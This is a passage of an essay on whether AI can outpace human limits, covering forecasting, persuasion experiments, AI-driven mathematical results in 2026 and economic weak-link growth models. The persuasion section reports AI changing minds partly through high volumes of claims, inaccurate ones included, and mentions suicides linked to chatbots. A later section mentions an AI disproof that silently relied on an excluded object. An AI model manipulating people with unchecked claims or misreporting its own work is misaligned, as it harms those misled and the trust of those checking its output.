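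These results don't refute the prediction. AI has matched human forecasters but not outperformed them, many of the questions aren't about geopolitics, and neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup compared AI with a team of superforecasters working together with tools. The results don't confirm the prediction either, because AI would have to match the best human teams before overtaking them. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if AI scores now level off, and wrong if they keep rising well past those teams' scores.

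A better test may be coming. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts of political events by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, including Preseen. But the experts forecast only six events, far too few to settle the question.

### How AI caught up

The forecaster who works with Preseen believes AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's. Its great advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. AI therefore seems to have caught up largely by using more evidence rather than extracting more from the same evidence. This fits what Chollet and Sosin say about intelligence, but it also means AI could improve forecasts a great deal even if they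 are right.

Trained people had already shown that forecasts could be much more accurate than those of ordinary forecasters. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as other forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Small improvements can also be valuable when people compete. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is weak evidence of typical results, because many people bet and only the big winners make the news. But winnings from even a modest advantage compound quickly. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of their money each time will typically have about 150 times as much after 1,000 bets. A forecaster close to the limit can therefore take a lot of money from rivals who are only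 slightly worse.

Decisions often depend on conditional forecasts, which are harder than ordinary ones. A government may want to know how crime would change if it cut the police budget, not just whether crime will rise. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected AI to get better at them gradually, and thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

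### Persuasion

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

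| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It narrowed the gap, but their improvement could have been due to chance. The AI normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

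The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from volume, as it does in forecasting. Human slowness matters a great deal in written persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that it doesn't matter in most areas.

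These three experiments don't meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people give up nothing when they change an opinion about policy. The fourth came a little closer, with AI and professional canvassers asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers or automated tools.

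The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

Even so, the study weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. If humans were already near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have shifted opinions over 40% further than coached champions did. Whether AI can also talk people into harming their own interests is a separate question. *AI is not normal technology* counts suicides linked to chatbots as evidence that it can, but these cases don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a human manipulator. Researchers can't ethically test this experimentally, so better evidence may have to come from comparing how often AI and human fraudsters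 succeed.

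## Whether new problems need more than knowledge and reasoning

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that some problems need new ideas, which knowledge and reasoning may not supply. If so, an AI that had read everything and never made a logical mistake could still make no progress on some of the problems people most want to solve.

When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei in 2023, he asked why language models had memorised much of what people have written but hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two facts in the medical literature together point to a cure.

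Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model* that good students answer questions other people set, while scientists like Einstein ask questions that go against what they were taught. Wolf himself had been an excellent student but found during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He thought AI companies were building models that resembled good students, because they measured progress with exams whose answers somebody already knew. He feared the result would be "yes-men on servers" rather than the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei had predicted.

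Wolf and Amodei both cite the long delay before biologists used CRISPR to edit genes. Amodei thinks it shows a need for more talented researchers, while Wolf thinks researchers knew the facts but didn't ask what else they could do with them. The delay is consistent with both explanations, because nobody knows what sort of thinking was missing.

For a while, the evidence supported the sceptics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers with solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had listed these problems as open because he didn't know of the papers.

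### Four kinds of novelty

"Discovery" covers at least four different achievements, and a machine might manage some of them but not others.

Recombination joins ideas that people already have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. He found no paper that connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later gave his idea some support.

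Search means trying many candidates and testing whether each one succeeds. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for exceptions and found one that anyone can check with a calculator: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A new question can open up a field. In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of English counties and wondered whether four colours were enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any map. Mapmakers had little use for the answer, but a century of attempts to find it helped build graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

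A new framework changes how people pose their questions. Le Verrier proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory. In 1915 Einstein replaced that theory with one in which matter curves space and time, which explained the orbit without Vulcan.

Swanson's discovery is almost exactly the kind Patel thought a well-read machine should be able to make, and it only required combining existing knowledge. Wolf's complaint was about questions and frameworks, so it would still hold even if AI fully met Patel's expectation.

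### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI system helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebra that dates from 1939. The conjecture is about rules that move every point in space, where each new coordinate is calculated from the old ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It says that if you can always work out exactly where a point started from where it ended up and a rough idea of where it started, then you can also do so from the end point alone.

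The mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a rule that disproves the conjecture. It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the end point which of the three a point came from. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that he thanked his colleague Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final.

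*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result using Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step, and extends it to all higher dimensions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

The counterexample is easy to check but was hard to find. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a general rule of this size has 360 coefficients, which would have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once. The mathematician Terence Tao concluded in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found it, beyond his use of AI. Van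 den Essen then showed a route that needs only elementary mathematics.

Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying simple polynomials together, though he had no fully satisfying explanation for why one step works. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) used another mathematician's geometric explanation to construct families of counterexamples. Experts had apparently overlooked a combination of fairly simple parts for 87 years.

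People supplied the questions, including one about the Gaussian moments conjecture. Mathematicians already knew that this conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so once the Jacobian conjecture was disproved, the Gaussian moments conjecture had to be false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how a person told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian moments conjecture might exist. ChatGPT produced one with four variables without further help. After seeing it, Claude Fable 5 found one with three.

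### Erdős's problems under controlled conditions

Individual successes don't show how often AI succeeds. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and rarely say what an attempt cost or how much human experts helped. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that meets most of these objections. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Five AI models made one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, solved two. The other four models, from OpenAI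 and Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch AI, which ran the test, also let Astra make less systematic attempts, often with a larger budget. Astra solved three more conjectures this way, bringing its total to five. Another 172 attempts, at 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000 and calls breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

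The oldest of the five problems dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of what repeated doubling gives. The best known construction got down to about 44%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers in the set, the fraction can be as small as you like.

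This proof contradicted Erdős, and Astra's answer to a problem about networks contradicted what he and two colleagues had suspected. Other AI systems disproved the Jacobian conjecture and, in May, Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. So "yes-men" is a poor description of what these systems produce. But disagreeing with experts took none of the courage that Wolf admires. A computer checks the logic, and a disproof can pass that test as readily as a proof, whatever experts believed.

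The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom expected solutions to these problems to contain important new ideas "with high probability". They also warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell such a solution from one with important new ideas. Scientific American reports that the key step in another of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The 2019 paper's co-author called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

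These are all cases of recombination, and they answer Patel's question. The last one also shows that recombination can be fruitful, though people often take fruitfulness as a sign of something deeper.

### The 722 manuscripts

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the test, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results and include claimed proofs of several famous conjectures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it thought significant enough.

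That is about one family for every 11 problems, but it isn't a success rate, since a family can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to include. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

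Experts have checked only part of this work. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors. It revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

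Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that it proves the intended result. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) mentions an allegation that one AI disproof failed because the system had, without noting it, used an object the conjecture excludes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, although the study's leader, Anders Hansen, believes the code does contain a solution.

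The dispute over Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is more serious. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, and called this part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who often criticises hype in physics, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. When the full manuscript came out, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw "little in the way of the new ideas that will be necessary". If Woit is right, the problem remains open even though the proof may be logically sound.

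### The disputed enzyme

Outside mathematics, it is much harder to tell who or what made a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

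The two statements don't contradict each other, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. But if the Copenhagen group is right, this isn't the kind of discovery Patel asked about, because the crucial knowledge came from years of laboratory work rather than from connecting published facts. The case would still show that AI can help biologists who have unpublished data.

A similar dispute arose in mathematics. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, and they accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. The dispute affects how much credit the model deserves, but not whether the proof is correct. Anyone can check the proof by reading it or running the code, whereas confirming a claim about an enzyme requires experiments.

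### Why cheap checking matters

The clearest successes come from fields where people can check an answer much more easily than they can find one. Easy checking lets developers reward a model for correct answers millions of times during training without asking a person to mark them. It also helps when the model is in use. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can check all 300 proofs using only computing time, but an expert who needs a day for each proof would spend most of a year reading mostly wrong ones.

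A proof of a general claim has to cover every possibility, but a single counterexample is enough to refute it. This helps explain why so many of AI's mathematical results in 2026 are disproofs. Those results may make AI look better at mathematics than it is, because the false conjectures were easier targets than the true ones.

How easily a result can be checked also affects whether people hear about it. A correct proof in Lean makes news within hours, but if an AI proposed a brilliant theory of inflation or schizophrenia, economists and doctors might argue about it for years. AI has also produced much weaker results so far in open-ended machine-learning research, where no program can grade a paper. Some of the gap between mathematics and other fields may therefore come from how quickly people can recognise a success.

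Mathematical proofs are getting easier to check. An OpenAI model's 18-page disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances took 1.2 million lines of code to write in Lean, mostly because a deep earlier result had to be proved from scratch. In August, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model needed 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem and 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. As more of mathematics becomes available in Lean, AI should be able to tackle subjects that are now too laborious to check.

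This supports the view that checkable problems are just the first ones AI solves. Checking will stay slower in medicine and biology, but that only repeats the sceptics' first premise and doesn't show that AI lacks ideas.

### Questions and frameworks

The results of 2026 show that AI can recombine known ideas and search for answers at the level of research mathematics. They also weaken the third premise, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which problems need more than knowledge and reasoning. Elementary mathematics was enough to settle the Jacobian conjecture, though before July a mathematician could reasonably have said that it needed a new idea.

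The evidence that AI can ask fruitful questions is mixed. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that in his work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on the way to a theorem) is often much harder than proving them. An AI that writes a long, original proof has to find such statements itself, so it already asks useful questions when somebody else has set the goal. It also gets quick feedback, because a good lemma brings the theorem closer.

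There is much less evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile goal. Noahpinion expects people to keep telling AI which mathematics to do, and why. Asking the question can be a large part of the achievement. After OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten major problems, people got older models to solve at least one of them in an ordinary chat, according to the newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The older models may have had the ability all along, although the news that a solution existed was a valuable hint.

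The October manuscripts may contain questions that the model invented. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. Even if the model did invent them, new questions aren't necessarily fruitful. Guthrie's question proved fruitful over decades, and the systems that might have produced a comparable one are only months old, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that AI can't produce one.

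AI came closest to producing a new framework in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several recent results share an approach based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in any number of dimensions. The proofs come with Lean code, but there is no public record yet that human mathematicians have fully checked them. If they hold up, AI will have developed a general method rather than a string of separate solutions. It would still have used that method to answer a question in the terms people set in 1979, whereas Einstein changed what physicists meant by gravity.

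The need for easy checking doesn't rule out an achievement like Einstein's. He tested general relativity by calculating Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades earlier, so he needed no new experiment to know he was on the right track. One proposed test of AI is to train a model only on texts from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at the same theory. Success would be strong evidence that AI can replace a scientific framework, but failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from, because far less text exists from before 1911.

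## Why one slow step limits the whole

The sceptics' fourth premise is that an idea changes little until somebody has tested it, built it and put it to use, and that better thinking does not speed up some of that work. Computer engineers and economists have both worked out how much one slow step holds back a process when its other steps speed up.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits the gain. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, applies to any series of steps. If one step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

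Suppose a software project takes 100 days, 30 for writing code and 70 for everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing it and talking to customers. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes 70 days and runs 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. A tool that made coding ten times as fast would already cut the project to 73 days, so making coding instant saves just three more. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 of the 100 days.

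The law assumes that when people save time on one step, they spend it on the remaining steps, as a developer working alone would. If a company's reviewers already have all the code they can read, faster coding only lengthens the review queue until some of the coders start reviewing.

### The economists' version

Economists use a more general formula, which allows one input to make up partly for a shortage of another. A production function gives the output that a firm or a country gets from its inputs. With two inputs and a constant elasticity of substitution, it is

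*Y* = (*aX*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*)*H*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- *Y* is output.
- *X* is the automated input, such as code that AI writes.
- *H* is the human input, such as reviewing the code.
- *a* is the weight of the automated input, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity near zero, because one is useless without the other. Two brands of petrol have a very high one.

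If the two inputs have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.25, the value that Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the inner exponent is −3 and the formula becomes *Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3). Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If the automated input rises 2.8-fold, *X*^−3 falls from 1 to about 0.046, and output rises to 1.24. If the automated input becomes infinite, *X*^−3 falls to zero, but the human term stays at ½, so output rises only to 1.26.

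With an elasticity of 2, the inner exponent is +½. The automated term then grows without limit, and so does output.

| Automated input | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as much | 1.24 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| 10 times as much | 1.26 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.26 | 10 | 30 |
| Infinite | 1.26 | No limit | No limit |

Whether a limit exists therefore depends on whether the elasticity is below 1.

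### From O-rings to AI

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Kremer's model multiplies together the quality of each step, so one bad step can ruin the product however well people do the others.

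If a product depends on ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it works only 35% of the time. Perfecting one step raises that by about 4 percentage points. But once the other nine are perfect, perfecting the tenth adds 10 points. So improving the other steps makes the last weak one more valuable to fix, which gives firms a growing reason to automate it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies similar reasoning to AI. It combines automation with Baumol's cost disease, the older idea that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their goods become cheap, so people spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still hard to produce. In one simulation in the paper, the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income and the economy grows at a steady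 rate.

They also let AI automate research. If the elasticity is below 1, growth reaches a singularity only if AI takes over every research task. If it were above 1, accumulating ordinary machines would make incomes explode, even without further automation. Since this hasn't happened, they consider an elasticity below 1 the natural assumption.

In the model, an explosion in intelligence also does not guarantee one in output. An AI with unlimited ability at cognitive tasks could not produce unlimited goods while physical tasks remained essential. It would first have to discover how to make those tasks vastly more productive. Aghion and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for some tasks even after full automation. Computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics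 limit further gains.

### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to quantify these weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that a machine can fully replace a person at any task it can do. In their model, however, one task's output is still a poor substitute for another's, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. So the claim that AI replaces workers instead of helping them is no objection to the model.

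From this they derive the most that output can rise when some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is those tasks' share of total costs today. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19%.

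One argument for the low elasticity comes from the history of computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computers became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks that people still did by hand would soon have limited the gains from better machines. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement the economists themselves call "heroic".

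Weak links may also mean that AI's harms arrive before its benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that damaging one link in a chain can cause great harm. Someone with an AI that excels only at software could hack a financial system or a virology laboratory, even though the same AI would add little to total output.

### When the last steps fall

The limit lasts only until every step is automated. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.25, and AI takes over a tenth of them each year. For simplicity, suppose also that machines can do unlimited amounts of any task they take over. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, first if people who lose their tasks don't switch to others, and then if they move to the tasks that remain.

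| Year | Tasks left to people | Output if nobody moves | Output if people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.2 | 22 |
| 10 | None | No limit | No limit |

AI advances at the same pace throughout, but output in the right-hand column grows by 15% in the first year and about 150% in the ninth. Anyone who extended the trend from year 1 would badly underestimate year 9. Even if nobody moves, output is only 2.2 times its starting level when AI does 90% of the tasks, but the limit disappears a year later.

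Real machines are not infinitely productive, so the final jump would be smaller and less abrupt. Energy, land and materials would also become limits, but output could still rise enormously before they stopped its growth.

The table also assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. If AI instead took over a fixed share of the *remaining* tasks each year, it would never automate all of them, and output would grow at a steady rate rather than explode. This happens in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues in which workers keep two-thirds of all income. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly the last tasks will be automated, and whether all of them will be.

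Economists' models differ on whether one slow step limits the whole economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which machines improve with data. When tasks need each other, investment shifts towards those with little data, and the economy approaches full automation in the long run. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), if there is even one essential physical task that machines can never do, people keep working no matter how much computing power there is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become singular despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough. These results don't show which tasks will be hard to automate in practice, because each depends on what its model assumes about the hardest tasks.

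A slow step could also limit AI research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that progress slows if the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly, even while AI gets rapidly better at the rest. Limited computing power for experiments could also hold back progress, even if the research no longer needed people.

### Working around the slow step

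Another reply to the sceptics is that people reorganise their work when one input becomes cheap. The last column of the table shows the simplest way to do this, moving workers to the tasks that machines can't do. By year 5 this doubles the number of people per remaining task, which doubles output from 1.26 to 2.5. The gain depends on whether people can switch tasks. A translator can probably learn to check machine translations, but few translators can become surgeons.

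Firms can also drop a slow step. Imagine a translation agency that spends 60% of its time writing drafts and 40% checking them. If AI writes the drafts instantly, the agency can work at most 2.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But it might check only the tenth of its work where errors are dangerous, such as contracts and medical leaflets. Checking would then take 4% of the original time, and the agency could work 25 times as fast. The product would be worse because it would contain more mistakes, but many customers would accept that for a much lower price.

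Jones and Tonetti's model allows for part of this. In it, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they can do it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. The list of tasks never changes, so nobody can make a task unnecessary or invent a product that avoids it. Jones and Tonetti also explored adding new products, and say this gave many of the same predictions but made the model much more complicated.

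Reorganisation has limits too. An agency can decide not to check an email, but a drug company can't decide to skip its clinical trials.

### How firm is the elasticity?

Inputs are usually easier to replace over long periods than over short ones. When petrol becomes expensive, drivers can do little at first except drive less, but over the years they can buy different cars or move closer to work. Likewise, in Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, but machines and labour replace each other more easily than that once firms have time to change which tasks they automate. An elasticity measured soon after a new tool arrives may therefore be too low for a forecast decades ahead.

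This matters because the ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. If the automated tasks account for half of all costs, their formula gives these ceilings:

| Elasticity | Most that output can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the time saved. At 0.9, output still has a ceiling, but it is so high that an economy near it would be unrecognisable. Evidence that the elasticity is below 1 therefore doesn't show that the gains will be small.

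The sceptics can answer that almost all published estimates lie below 1, most of them well below. Jones and Tonetti cite a review whose preferred estimate for capital and labour is 0.3, and recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Even 0.7 would allow only a fivefold rise in the example above. But all these estimates come from economies in which people still did much of the work, so applying them to an economy in which machines do nearly everything means extrapolating far beyond the data.

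### Slow gains, then perhaps sudden ones

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, early growth is a poor guide to later growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* took its figure of 4% by 2040 from an earlier draft of this work. Growth looks the same for about 75 years in two of the simulated futures, one in which it eventually explodes because machines take over every task and another in which it dwindles because 3% of tasks always need people.

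If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor believes automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

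This theory therefore predicts a small effect on the economy today whether or not an explosion follows, so a small effect neither rules out an explosion nor is evidence for one. The number of tasks that still need people, and how fast that number is falling, would be more informative than total output, especially if the remaining tasks are the ones that have been hardest to automate.

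## What happened when AI sped up software development

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, divided the difficulty of making software into two parts. The essential part is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its components should fit together, and the accidental part is writing those decisions in a form that a computer can run. Brooks predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He reasoned, as in Amdahl's law, that removing the accidental part could bring a tenfold gain only if that part was more than nine-tenths of the work.

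AI coding tools test his argument because they make code much less work to write but leave people to decide what is worth writing. Software is also the best available test of the weak-link theory. Programmers adopted AI early, and the output of each stage of their work is easy to count. Software faces few physical obstacles, since no cells have to grow and a finished program can reach millions of users in a day. If a large gain in coding shrinks before it reaches users, the cause must be mostly how people work and what they want.

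### From lines of code to releases

The study that produced the 0.25 elasticity of substitution also has the most detailed evidence on how gains shrink. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, and counted their output at six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, repositories and releases. A commit is a group of related changes saved together. A pull request asks colleagues to review changes and add them to the main version. Each project has its own repository, and a release is a numbered version for people to use.

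The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code, edit many files while the developer watches and corrects them. Autonomous agents work through a whole task independently and return a pull request. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the starting level |
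|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 |

The last column is the sum of the three separate effects, so it doesn't show what happened to one group of developers as they adopted each tool in turn. The table gives no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't release software by themselves.

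Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI tends to write longer code than people do. But the gains are also smaller for releases than for commits and pull requests, whose numbers don't grow just because the code is wordy.

### How the comparison works

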